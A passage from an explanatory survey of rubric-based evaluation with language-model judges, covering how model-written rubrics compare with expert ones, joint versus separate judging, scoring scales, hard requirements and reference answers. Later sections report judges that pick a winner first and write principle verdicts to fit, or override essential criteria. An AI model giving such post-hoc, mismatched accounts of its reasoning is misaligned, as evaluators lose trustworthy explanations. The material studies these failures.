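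Recall is the share of expert criteria that the model found, here 2 of 4, or 50%. The unmatched share is the proportion of the model's criteria that match nothing in the expert's list, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Precision is the remainder, 40%. The F1 score combines recall and precision, and is low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 + 0.4} = 0.44.$$

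*RubricBench* uses all three measures but calls the unmatched share the "hallucination rate". That name is too harsh, because the advice about rings is sound even though the expert didn't include it.

All three figures depend on what counts as a match. In *RubricBench*, a language model counts two criteria as a match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers. "Gives correct first aid" is too broad to match the criterion on running water. People agreed with the model's decisions on 79% of 200 sampled criteria.

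Measured agreement between generated and expert rubrics depends heavily on the rule used to match their criteria. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared model-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. F1 was around 0.5 when a model rated similarity on a scale from 0 to 9, and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. F1 scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same matching rule.

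Some measures avoid the matching problem by comparing the scores or verdicts that rubrics produce.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of expert criteria with a match | Counts vital and minor criteria equally |
| Unmatched share | Share of generated criteria without a match | Counts useful additions as errors |
| Redundancy | Share of pairs of generated criteria that are too similar | Misses criteria that differ in wording but always give the same verdict |
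| Rank correlation | Whether both rubrics put the same answers in the same order | Depends on which answers the evaluator chose |
| Mean absolute difference | How far apart the two rubrics' scores are | Does not show whether the order is right |
| Preference accuracy | How often a judge using the rubric picks the labelled answer | Rewards a right verdict reached for a wrong reason |
| Interventional transfer | Edit an answer to pass or fail one rubric, then score it with the other | Depends on the quality of the edits |

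*FinAutoRubric* (2026) tests generated rubrics for financial research and reports both how closely they match the order of expert scores and how far the scores differ. If an expert rubric gives three answers 40, 60 and 80, and a generated one gives them 60, 80 and 100, the ranking is the same but every score is 20 points too high, which could change which answers meet a pass mark.

Generated and expert rubrics can also agree only weakly on how to rank answers. *GenRubric* (2026) used both kinds of rubric to score eight models' answers to each of 700 queries. With rubrics generated by GPT-5.2, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings.

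### How the researchers built RubricBench

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, each with a human preference label. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and scientific reasoning about 24% each, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%.

The researchers kept a pair if it was difficult in at least one of three ways:

- The prompt had several requirements, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for grandparents, for instance, should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't say so.
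- The worse answer looked better, because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident.
- Judge models' written reasoning about the pair contained at least two distinct fallacies.

Experts then wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no questions.

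Each judge compared the answers in three ways: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the expert rubric.

| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
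| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Expert rubrics beat the judges' own rubrics by 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, but it started well below chance and finished only 7.8 points above chance. The other judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points from their own rubrics.

The gap was widest on safety prompts. Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3% on these prompts with rubrics it wrote using one common method, and 91.3% with the experts' rubrics. In one example, a user asked for a sexualised description of a real celebrity. The expert rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric had a criterion for supplying every requested detail. Safety prompts are too few to explain the overall gap, which would still be about 24 points for this judge without them.

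### What the generated rubrics missed

The researchers also compared the text of the rubrics. They tested five methods of prompting a model to write criteria.

| Method | Recall (%) | Unmatched (%) | F1 (%) | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 35.4 | 54.1 | 38.3 | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 53.8 | 68.7 | 38.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenRubrics | 47.5 | 72.6 | 31.5 | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 40.4 | 76.2 | 28.3 | 13.2 |
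| TICK | 26.3 | 74.1 | 24.8 | 6.3 |

Longer lists generally included more of the expert criteria, but also more criteria that matched none of them. CheckEval had the highest recall, possibly because it starts from general criteria that people wrote.

One prompt asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, so the expert rubric requires the answer to say so, define a supported subset, and provide code for it. The model's rubric instead assumes that full coverage is possible and requires particular libraries and a particular programming pattern. The expert rubric favours Response B, which explains the problem and proposes a limited version, whereas the model's rubric favours Response A, a partial converter that claims to handle everything.

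In another case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The expert rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate rather than guess it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% wins. This expert standard is easier to dispute, since some users would welcome a calculation with a clearly stated assumption.

In both cases the model's rubric lists features of a complete response to the request as written, but a good response needed to question the request first. An evaluator using such rubrics to compare models would penalise the more candid model.

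### More sampling did not close the gap

In *RubricBench*, sampling several rubrics and combining them to recover criteria that a model sometimes leaves out did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't help either. Over successive rounds, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

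Gemini-3-Flash scored higher when given more expert criteria. With two criteria drawn at random from each expert rubric, it scored 75.4%, which was already higher than its score with 32 generated rubrics. With eight, it scored 85.3%.

A later experiment suggests why repeated sampling adds little. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, generated rubrics for reviewing the documents behind company purchases and other deals. Each of the four test tasks had 58 to 73 expert criteria. Generating more criteria with an existing search method raised recall by at most 1.5 points. New search methods, such as going through the contract clause by clause or following one company's name across documents, raised it by 6 to 10 points.

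GPT-5.6-sol found 78% of the expert criteria on average with a single request, far more than any method in *RubricBench*. The model is newer, but the documents also contain much of what a reviewer must check and the matching rule is looser, so the difference doesn't measure how much models have improved.

The combined search covered 87.6% of the expert rubric, but it produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. When Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidates without using the rubric, the top 60 covered only 34.9% of it. When the selection used the rubric, 60 criteria were enough to cover the same 87.6%. Selecting criteria was therefore harder than generating them. Part of this gap comes from the crude ranking rule, which favours criteria that resemble many others and so tends to pick near-duplicates. The researchers used the same model to write and match criteria, and no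 person checked the matches.

### Errors that remain with an expert rubric

Even with expert rubrics, the best judges in *RubricBench* were right only about 85% of the time. On a random sample of 100 pairs, Gemini scored 83% with the expert rubrics, while people using the same rubrics scored 92%. The 9-point difference suggests how much accuracy the model loses in applying a rubric. People also got the other 8% of pairs wrong, which may be due to flaws in the rubrics or labels.

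The researchers describe four kinds of error by model judges:

- **Ignoring an essential criterion.** A rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.
- **Changing the priorities.** A rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge counted the criteria each answer met and chose a screenplay about a fictional player.
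- **Adding a standard.** Two answers about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge chose one for fitting "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric didn't mention.
- **Failing to reject.** For the SQL request, the judge chose an answer because its code compiled, although the conversion itself consisted only of comments.

Some of these examples may not be judge errors. In the quarterback case, the other answer named a real player but set the story in college football and did not use a screenplay format, so it failed both essential criteria. In the water case, the rubric did not distinguish between the answers and had no rule for ties. An expert rubric needs to state which criteria are essential and what to do when two answers meet all of them.

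### Does the gap hold on ordinary prompts?

The selection of pairs in *RubricBench* probably makes unaided judges look worse than they would in everyday use. In many pairs the worse answer looks better, and one filter picked out cases where judge models reasoned badly. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric scored 55.2% on *RubricBench* and averaged 87.0% on three ordinary reward-model benchmarks. Even a perfect rubric could raise that average by at most 13 points.

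Rubrics that a judge writes for itself can also lower its scores on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B's own rubrics raised its score on *RubricBench* from 55.2% to 59.0% but lowered its average on the ordinary benchmarks from 87.0% to 78.5%. When a judge already does well, a rubric that misses something important can make its judgments worse.

The same researchers tested newer models on *RubricBench*. The last column shows results with criteria learned from preference data.

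| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Own rubric | Learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | not tested |

GPT-5.4 gained nothing from writing its own rubric, so using a newer model does not necessarily solve the problem. The table also casts doubt on the smaller gains in the original experiment. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% in the table and 40.2% in the original experiment, on the same benchmark. A difference in prompts or procedure was enough to turn the original 6.5-point gain from its own rubric into a 4.3-point loss. The advantage of expert rubrics is far larger than this discrepancy, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% with them in the table, close to the original 84.7%.

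### Learned criteria that match expert accuracy

*Support Vector Rubrics* narrowed the gap to 0.3 points. Its method gives a model many pairs of answers with preference labels and prompts it to identify what distinguishes the better answer in each. The resulting criteria go into a bank, and each gets a learned weight. The method then finds pairs that the bank judges wrongly or only narrowly right, and adds criteria for those. For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria from the bank before it is given any answers.

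Part of this success may come from the preference labels used in training, which were taken from HelpSteer3, also one of *RubricBench*'s sources. The researchers removed training examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the remaining labels may still reflect the same labellers' tastes.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned and expert criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 28%, so equal accuracy does not show that the system rediscovered the experts' criteria. When a user wanted a self-introduction polished, the learned criteria led the judge to prefer a tidy list of suggestions, while the expert rubric correctly required the revised text itself. In another case, the expert rubric rewarded completeness and led the judge to prefer a long email with topics the user hadn't asked for, while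 the learned criteria correctly favoured a short one.

The weights mattered as much as the criteria. Giving the six chosen criteria equal weight reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, so someone who copied the criteria into a prompt without their weights could lose most of the benefit.

### When an unmatched criterion is still useful

An expert rubric reflects what one professional thinks matters, or what a few people have agreed matters. A generated criterion may add a sound requirement that the expert rubric lacks, as in the burn example, or test the same thing in different words. Skalnes and colleagues therefore compared how the rubrics score answers. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench queries, had the model edit each answer to pass or fail every criterion in one rubric, and scored the result with the other rubric.

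When the model edited answers to fail a generated rubric, the edited answers also failed 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. Editing answers to pass a generated rubric had little effect on how many expert criteria they met. With rubrics from Opus-5, the answers gained 11% of the expert criteria they had previously failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was not clearly above zero.

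The contrast is partly an effect of the edits. Making an answer fail a whole generated rubric cut it to 42% of its original length on average, and that much deletion would make an answer worse by almost any standard. But the contrast also appeared when the model edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened answers by only 8%. When the model edited an answer to pass a generated criterion it had initially failed, the expert score stayed the same for 82–87% of those criteria.

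This is a problem when comparing strong models, because both usually pass the obvious criteria and the result depends on the criteria that at least one of them fails. In this experiment, those were the generated criteria most weakly related to expert judgement. A generated rubric may be good enough to detect that an update has badly damaged a model but unreliable for deciding which of two good models is better.

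### GER-Eval: stable scores that people may not share

A judge can also apply a rubric consistently without agreeing with people. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, all now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B), wrote criteria for four datasets and scored 50 examples from each.

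The first results column shows the agreement between each model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt, when the model used its own rubric. The second shows the agreement between human scores and those each model gave using the human rubric without examples. Each range covers the five models.

| Dataset | Stability under own rubric | Correlation with people under human rubric |
|---|---|---|
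| USR, dialogue | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 0.62 to 0.95 | 0.31 to 0.65 |
| SummEval, news summaries | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| SumPubMed, biomedical summaries | 0.25 to 0.71 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

The models were fairly stable except on biomedical summaries, where their scores also had little correlation with people's scores. Siro and colleagues say that correlations with people reached about 0.8 to 0.9 on both dialogue and helpfulness, but their figures support this only for dialogue.

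Even the dialogue result may be too favourable. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.81 across all criteria combined, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.32 for naturalness to 0.72 for overall quality. The combined correlation can be higher than every individual one if some criteria typically get higher scores than others and the judge reproduces that difference, which makes it a weaker measure of whether the judge can tell a good reply from a bad one.

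Siro and colleagues also gave rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama to the other models. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the judges give the same scores and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. On dialogue, agreement was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.40 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion.

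Agreement on the same biomedical summaries was also low, at 0.10 to 0.31, when the five models used the human rubric, so the poor transfer is not specific to generated rubrics. The models probably lacked the knowledge to check the summaries, and a better rubric cannot supply all of that knowledge.

### Why generated principles help in some studies

These results seem to conflict with those in which generated principles improve a judge, largely because the studies make different comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy was 2.4 points higher when it wrote principles than when it wrote none, whereas *RubricBench* compares a judge's own criteria with an expert's. A judge can therefore benefit from its own principles and still score 20 points lower than it would with expert ones.

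Preference labels also matter. DeepSeek-GRM learned from them how to write principles, and C2 used them to train its judge to reject misleading rubrics. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, accuracy fell by 9.3 points when the model described what makes a good response instead of what distinguished the better answer in a labelled pair. A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone has no labels to guide it, and its results range from a modest gain to a clear loss.

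The level of detail requested explains another apparent conflict. In GER-Eval, 67–100% of the criteria that models wrote for the helpfulness dataset from a task description alone matched a human criterion, whereas in *RubricBench*, 54–76% of model-written criteria matched none. GER-Eval asked for general criteria for a whole dataset, such as coherence and relevance, which models produce easily. *RubricBench* asked for the requirements of a single prompt, including conditions the user didn't state.

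Generated principles are most useful as a draft, especially for prompts with explicit requirements. Experts' time is best spent on prompts where the model should refuse, ask a question or correct a false assumption.

### Auditing a rubric before use

An evaluator can audit a generated rubric on a small sample before relying on it, but this can still take substantial work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, six experts spent about 150 hours revising and testing rubrics that models had drafted.

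1. **Have an expert write criteria for a sample of prompts.** The expert should see neither the answers nor the generated rubric. Include some prompts that are impossible, unclear or unsafe, because generated rubrics often fail on these.

2. **Compare the two lists by hand.** Mark each missing expert criterion as essential or minor, and each unmatched generated one as useful, irrelevant or wrong. One missing essential criterion may matter more than a low F1 score. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which an incorrect answer passes because the rubric omits a requirement or states it too loosely.

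3. **Read each criterion for common faults.** The faults below come from *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, and the examples apply them to the burn prompt.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Gives good advice" | Name the advice |
| Several requirements in one | "Says to cool and cover the burn" | Split it |
| No facts to check against | "Gives the correct cooling time" | State the time and its source |
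| Redundant | Two criteria that both reward running water | Keep one |
| Easy to exploit | "Gives at least five tips" | Require specific, correct tips |
| Does not separate answers | "Is about burns" | Replace it with a more demanding criterion |

4. **Score answers of known quality.** Use good, partly correct, evasive and wrong answers, and check that the scores fall in the expected order. *Rubricon* removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. Have a person confirm that the bad answers really are bad. When Skalnes and colleagues compared physicians' answers with answers that a model had written to be poor, the expert rubrics preferred the physicians' only about 60% of the time.

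5. **Judge the same answers with no rubric, the generated rubric and the expert rubric.** Keep the judge the same, and compare its verdicts with human labels. If the generated rubric does worse than no rubric, do not use it. Check also whether the generated and expert rubrics rank the models in the same order.

6. **Revise the rubric and test it on new prompts.** Success on the prompts that prompted the revisions proves little. If the rubric still misses essential criteria on the new sample, have experts write the rubrics for that type of prompt.

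## Applying the principles to a response

Once the rubric is ready, the evaluator has to decide how the judge will apply it. The judge may see one principle or all of them at once, and give yes/no verdicts or graded scores. The evaluator must also decide how to combine the verdicts or scores and whether to supply a reference answer. Each choice can change the result even when the rubric and the answers stay the same.

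### All principles in one call, or one call for each

In joint judging, the judge receives the whole rubric and gives every verdict in one output, while in separate judging it receives one principle per call. Joint judging takes much less compute. If two models each answer 1,000 prompts and each prompt has ten principles, scoring the answers takes 2,000 joint calls or 20,000 separate ones, and every call has to include the prompt and the answer.

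The drawback of joint judging is rubric interference, in which the verdict on one principle changes depending on which others are judged with it. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by having four open models judge the same answers with the principles together and then one at a time. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same yes/no verdict both ways for 88.7% of principles, but all its verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. Scattered changes would produce roughly that figure, since ten verdicts that each had an independent 88.7% chance of matching would all match 30% of the time.

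When the researchers repeated a judgement with a different random seed, every model gave the same result at least 98% of the time, so random variation does not explain the changes. Changing only the order of the principles altered about 10% of Qwen3-32B's HealthBench verdicts, and adding irrelevant principles from other conversations altered about 11%. Longer rubrics also increased interference. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's joint and separate scores grew from 0.20 points with two principles to 0.36 with eight.

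In one example, a user asks for the term for managing ethical issues through policies and programmes, and the response is "business ethics management", with no citation. Qwen3-14B gave this response 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability when it judged each criterion separately, but 4, 2 and 4 when it judged them together. The total is 10 both times, so comparing only the totals would miss both changes.

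Interference is therefore likely to distort a list of a model's weaknesses, which depends on individual verdicts, more than a ranking based on totals. But it can affect totals too. On FLASK, a general test with three principles per answer, Qwen3-32B's joint and separate totals had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was higher on ResearchQA, at 0.91, but it is inflated because the number of principles there varies from one to eight, and answers with more principles tend to get higher totals whether the principles are judged jointly or separately.

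It is less clear that separate verdicts are more accurate. The researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as a reference. They also trained each model with their own method, SARA, which teaches a model to give the same verdicts jointly as separately.

| Agreement with GPT-4.1 (%) | Separate | Joint | Joint, after SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 | 80.6 |
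| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

The two larger models were slightly closer to GPT-4.1 when they judged separately, and the two smaller ones when they judged jointly. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so small differences mean little. The researchers acknowledge that a related principle may sometimes give useful context.

SARA uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. The model writes a joint judgement on all the principles, and the copy computes word probabilities for the analysis of each principle with only that principle in its prompt. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so SARA can only be as good as the separate verdicts given when the prompt contains one principle at a time. On ResearchQA, the share of answers for which all of Qwen3-8B's joint and separate verdicts matched rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, SARA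 also made Qwen3-8B more consistent but lowered its agreement with GPT-4.1 by 4.2 points, and it did not make Qwen3-32B more consistent.

A principle is worth judging in its own call if it could decide the comparison or will appear in a published list of weaknesses. Judging all the principles in one call is adequate for a first pass, provided that every model's answers are judged on the same principles in the same order.

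### Yes/no verdicts or a graded scale

A person can easily check a yes/no verdict, but it can't record partial success. For the burn prompt, a response that says "rinse it briefly" and one that never mentions water would both fail a principle that requires prolonged cooling. A graded scale can separate the two, but the judge must then decide where one level ends and the next begins.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three numerical scales. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on each scale, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The researchers averaged each group's scores, then measured agreement between the two averages with the intraclass correlation.

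| Agreement between people and models | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| SummEval, summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench, chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| STS-B, similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale overall and on four of the six benchmarks, including two on toxicity and moral choices that the table omits. The exceptions were STS-B and MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, which is the closest of the six to an evaluation of chat models, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale, but 25 items are too few for a firm conclusion.

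Agreement with people depended more on the judge than on the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral-7B, a small open model. These models are now old, so a current judge may respond to scales differently.

Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, so a rater could make distinctions as fine on the 0–5 scale as on the 0–100 scale. Their result therefore concerns the range of numbers and doesn't show that six levels are better than eleven. They did not test yes/no verdicts. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default for a graded principle, but the evidence for it is modest.

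Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, even after conversion to a common range. The same model's scores on the three scales had an average correlation of 0.95 on ToxiGen, the toxicity benchmark, but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. An evaluator who changes the scale should therefore judge the old answers again.

The interference experiments give a rough comparison of yes/no and graded verdicts. Qwen3-32B's joint and separate verdicts matched 88.7% of the time on HealthBench's yes/no principles, 72.0% on ResearchQA's 0–4 scale and 70.1% on FLASK's 1–5 scale. But the datasets cover different subjects, and verdicts are more likely to match by chance when there are only two options.

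A judge that compares two answers under one principle also needs a way to record a tie. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* reports that removing this option lowered a trained judge's average accuracy on two benchmarks only slightly, from 79.7% to 79.4%. The option is more valuable in a report on weaknesses, because if both answers to the burn prompt recommend running water, a forced choice would record a difference that doesn't exist.

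Yes/no verdicts suit principles that check facts or explicit limits, such as a word count. Qualities such as clarity are better scored on a short scale with a written description of each level.

### Weights and requirements that cannot be traded off

With a weighted sum, an answer's strengths can make up for any failure. Suppose an evaluator uses the following rubric for the burn prompt, and Answer P recommends putting butter on the burn.

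| Principle | Weight | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no harmful advice | 40% | not met | met |
| Recommends running water | 30% | met | not met |
| Is clearly written | 15% | met | met |
| Says when to see a doctor | 15% | met | not met |
| Weighted score | | 60% | 55% |

Answer P wins despite the harmful advice. The evaluator can prevent this by making the safety principle a hard requirement, so that any answer that fails it scores zero:

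$$\text{score} = \prod_j g_j \times \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 if the answer meets hard requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, $f_k$ is defined the same way for each remaining principle $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that principle. Answer P now scores zero, and Answer Q ranks higher.

As a compromise, HealthBench includes some criteria that describe bad behaviour and carry negative points. A serious fault lowers the score but doesn't reduce it to zero, and enough other merits can outweigh the penalty. The judge's instructions must explain that the criterion "contains inaccuracies" is met when the answer does contain them, because a judge could easily read "met" as praise.

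One wrong verdict on a hard requirement can decide the result. If a judge wrongly fails good answers on 5% of requirements, and its errors are independent, a good answer with four requirements has a 19% chance of scoring zero. With a weighted sum, wrongly failing an answer on one principle lowers its score only by that principle's weight. Hard requirements should therefore be few, and a person should check the failures that change a result.

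*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* prompts its judge to label each criterion a "Hard Rule" or a "Principle" and to decide by the formula "Hard Rules gate; Principles break ties". The paper doesn't test this formula against a weighted sum. The labels depend on how easily a judge can verify a criterion rather than on how much it matters. The prompt gives length as an example of a hard rule and correctness as an example of a principle, so a judge that followed it literally would favour a wrong answer of 100 words over a correct one of 101 when the limit is 100. The evaluator should instead choose the hard requirements by how much harm failing them would cause.

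A program should combine the verdicts, because a judge may not follow the rule for combining them. In *RubricBench*, judges sometimes chose an answer after noting that it failed an essential criterion.

### With or without a reference answer

A reference answer can improve a judge far more than any other choice in this section, but only for some tasks. With reference answers, DeepSeek-GRM-27B's average score on five tests of verifiable tasks rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, but the gains varied widely between tests.

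| Accuracy (%) | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | 55.6 | 99.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice, many subjects | 64.8 | 98.2 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 68.8 | 97.5 |
| MBPP-Plus, programming | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 59.8 | 75.9 |

With a multiple-choice question, the judge only has to compare the option each response chose with the correct one. A programming task has many correct solutions, so the judge must work out whether a different program does the same thing. The gain was smallest on IFEval, where very different texts can follow the same instructions.

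References take time to write and check, and a judge that follows them this closely will probably repeat any mistake in them. For an open-ended prompt, the judge may also reward responses for resembling a complete model answer. A safer option is to put only the verified facts, such as the recommended cooling time for a burn, into the principles and leave the judge to assess everything else.

### Verdicts written to fit the winner

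All these choices assume that the verdicts on the principles determine the overall verdict. A judge may instead pick a winner first and then write the verdicts on the principles to fit. For example, a judge that prefers the longer of two answers might rate it higher on accuracy, clarity and even brevity. If people also preferred the longer answer, a test that checks only the overall verdict will count the judgement as correct.

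A model comparing two answers can easily pick the right one despite flawed reasoning, since even a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often chose the answer labelled as better but gave a flawed critique. In mathematics, models very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. The proposed explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right one.

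*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says a presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other gives a clinical account of anxiety. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because the bullet points are easy to scan. The researchers call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons do not match a reference explanation.

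Their results on HelpSteer3, where people explained their preferences in writing, show how little final accuracy reveals about a judge's reasons.

| Judge | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 75.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 |
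| RRM-32B, a GRM from 2025 | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For HelpSteer3, it summarised what human reviewers had written. For the other two datasets, it had to invent a justification from the label alone, so those references may be rationalisations. A judge can also have a good reason that the reference omits. Lai and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the strongest models' reasons rarely fail to match the references.

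Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts more directly. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and each judge listed its five most important reasons. Another model then matched the two lists one to one. A judge's rationale consistency is the average share of the experts' points that it found:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}.$$

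Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|R_k|$ is the number of expert points in comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the total credit for the matches, with at most one per point.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. The experts had made four points, and o3 gave three of them, including that the losing answer left out the game's name and exceeded 100 characters, for a score of 0.75. The smaller model gave none of them and scored zero. It cited the emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" in the winning answer's favour, but did not count the characters. Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

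Even the best models reached only about 0.4. That figure somewhat understates their performance, because experts made up to seven points and judges could give only five reasons. The experts' points can also be debatable. The first advertisement in the losing answer has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without, so whether it broke the limit depends on whether hashtags count.

Training on the final verdict can make these problems worse. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The researchers suggest that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a judgement's text when the model chose the winner. The model may instead have stopped comparing the answers carefully because doing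 so earned no extra reward.

They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, so a judgement scored well only if it earned both. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The larger of their two models reached 82.0% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for the version trained on verdicts alone. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

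Lai and colleagues' training method, R-Align, similarly rewards a judgement only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With R-Align, accuracy was 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, training on verdicts alone slightly reduced spurious correctness on the same data, from 45.8% to 44.6%.

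They also used several judges to train other models. A judge's final accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the model it trained, while the share of its judgements with both a correct verdict and matching reasons correlated at 0.95. But the comparison covers only a handful of judges, and their accuracies all lie between 73% and 76%, which is too narrow a range to test accuracy well as a predictor. The result is also about training, and sound reasons may matter less for ranking finished models, though they matter a great deal to an evaluator who wants to explain the ranking.

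### STEP-GRM: checking one principle at a time

Both methods check a judge's reasons as a whole, whereas STEP-GRM, the system from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, checks the verdict on each principle. Its judge reads two answers, writes a rubric, marks each criterion as favouring A, favouring B or tied, and then names the overall winner. Training adds two kinds of supervision to the usual reward for a correct final verdict.

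One is privileged rubric guidance, which teaches the judge to write better criteria. The judge first writes its evaluation without help. The same model then rereads that text with a high-quality reference rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much the rubric changes the probability of each word $z_t$:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{with rubric}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid \text{without rubric}), \qquad g_t = \sigma(5\Delta_t).$$

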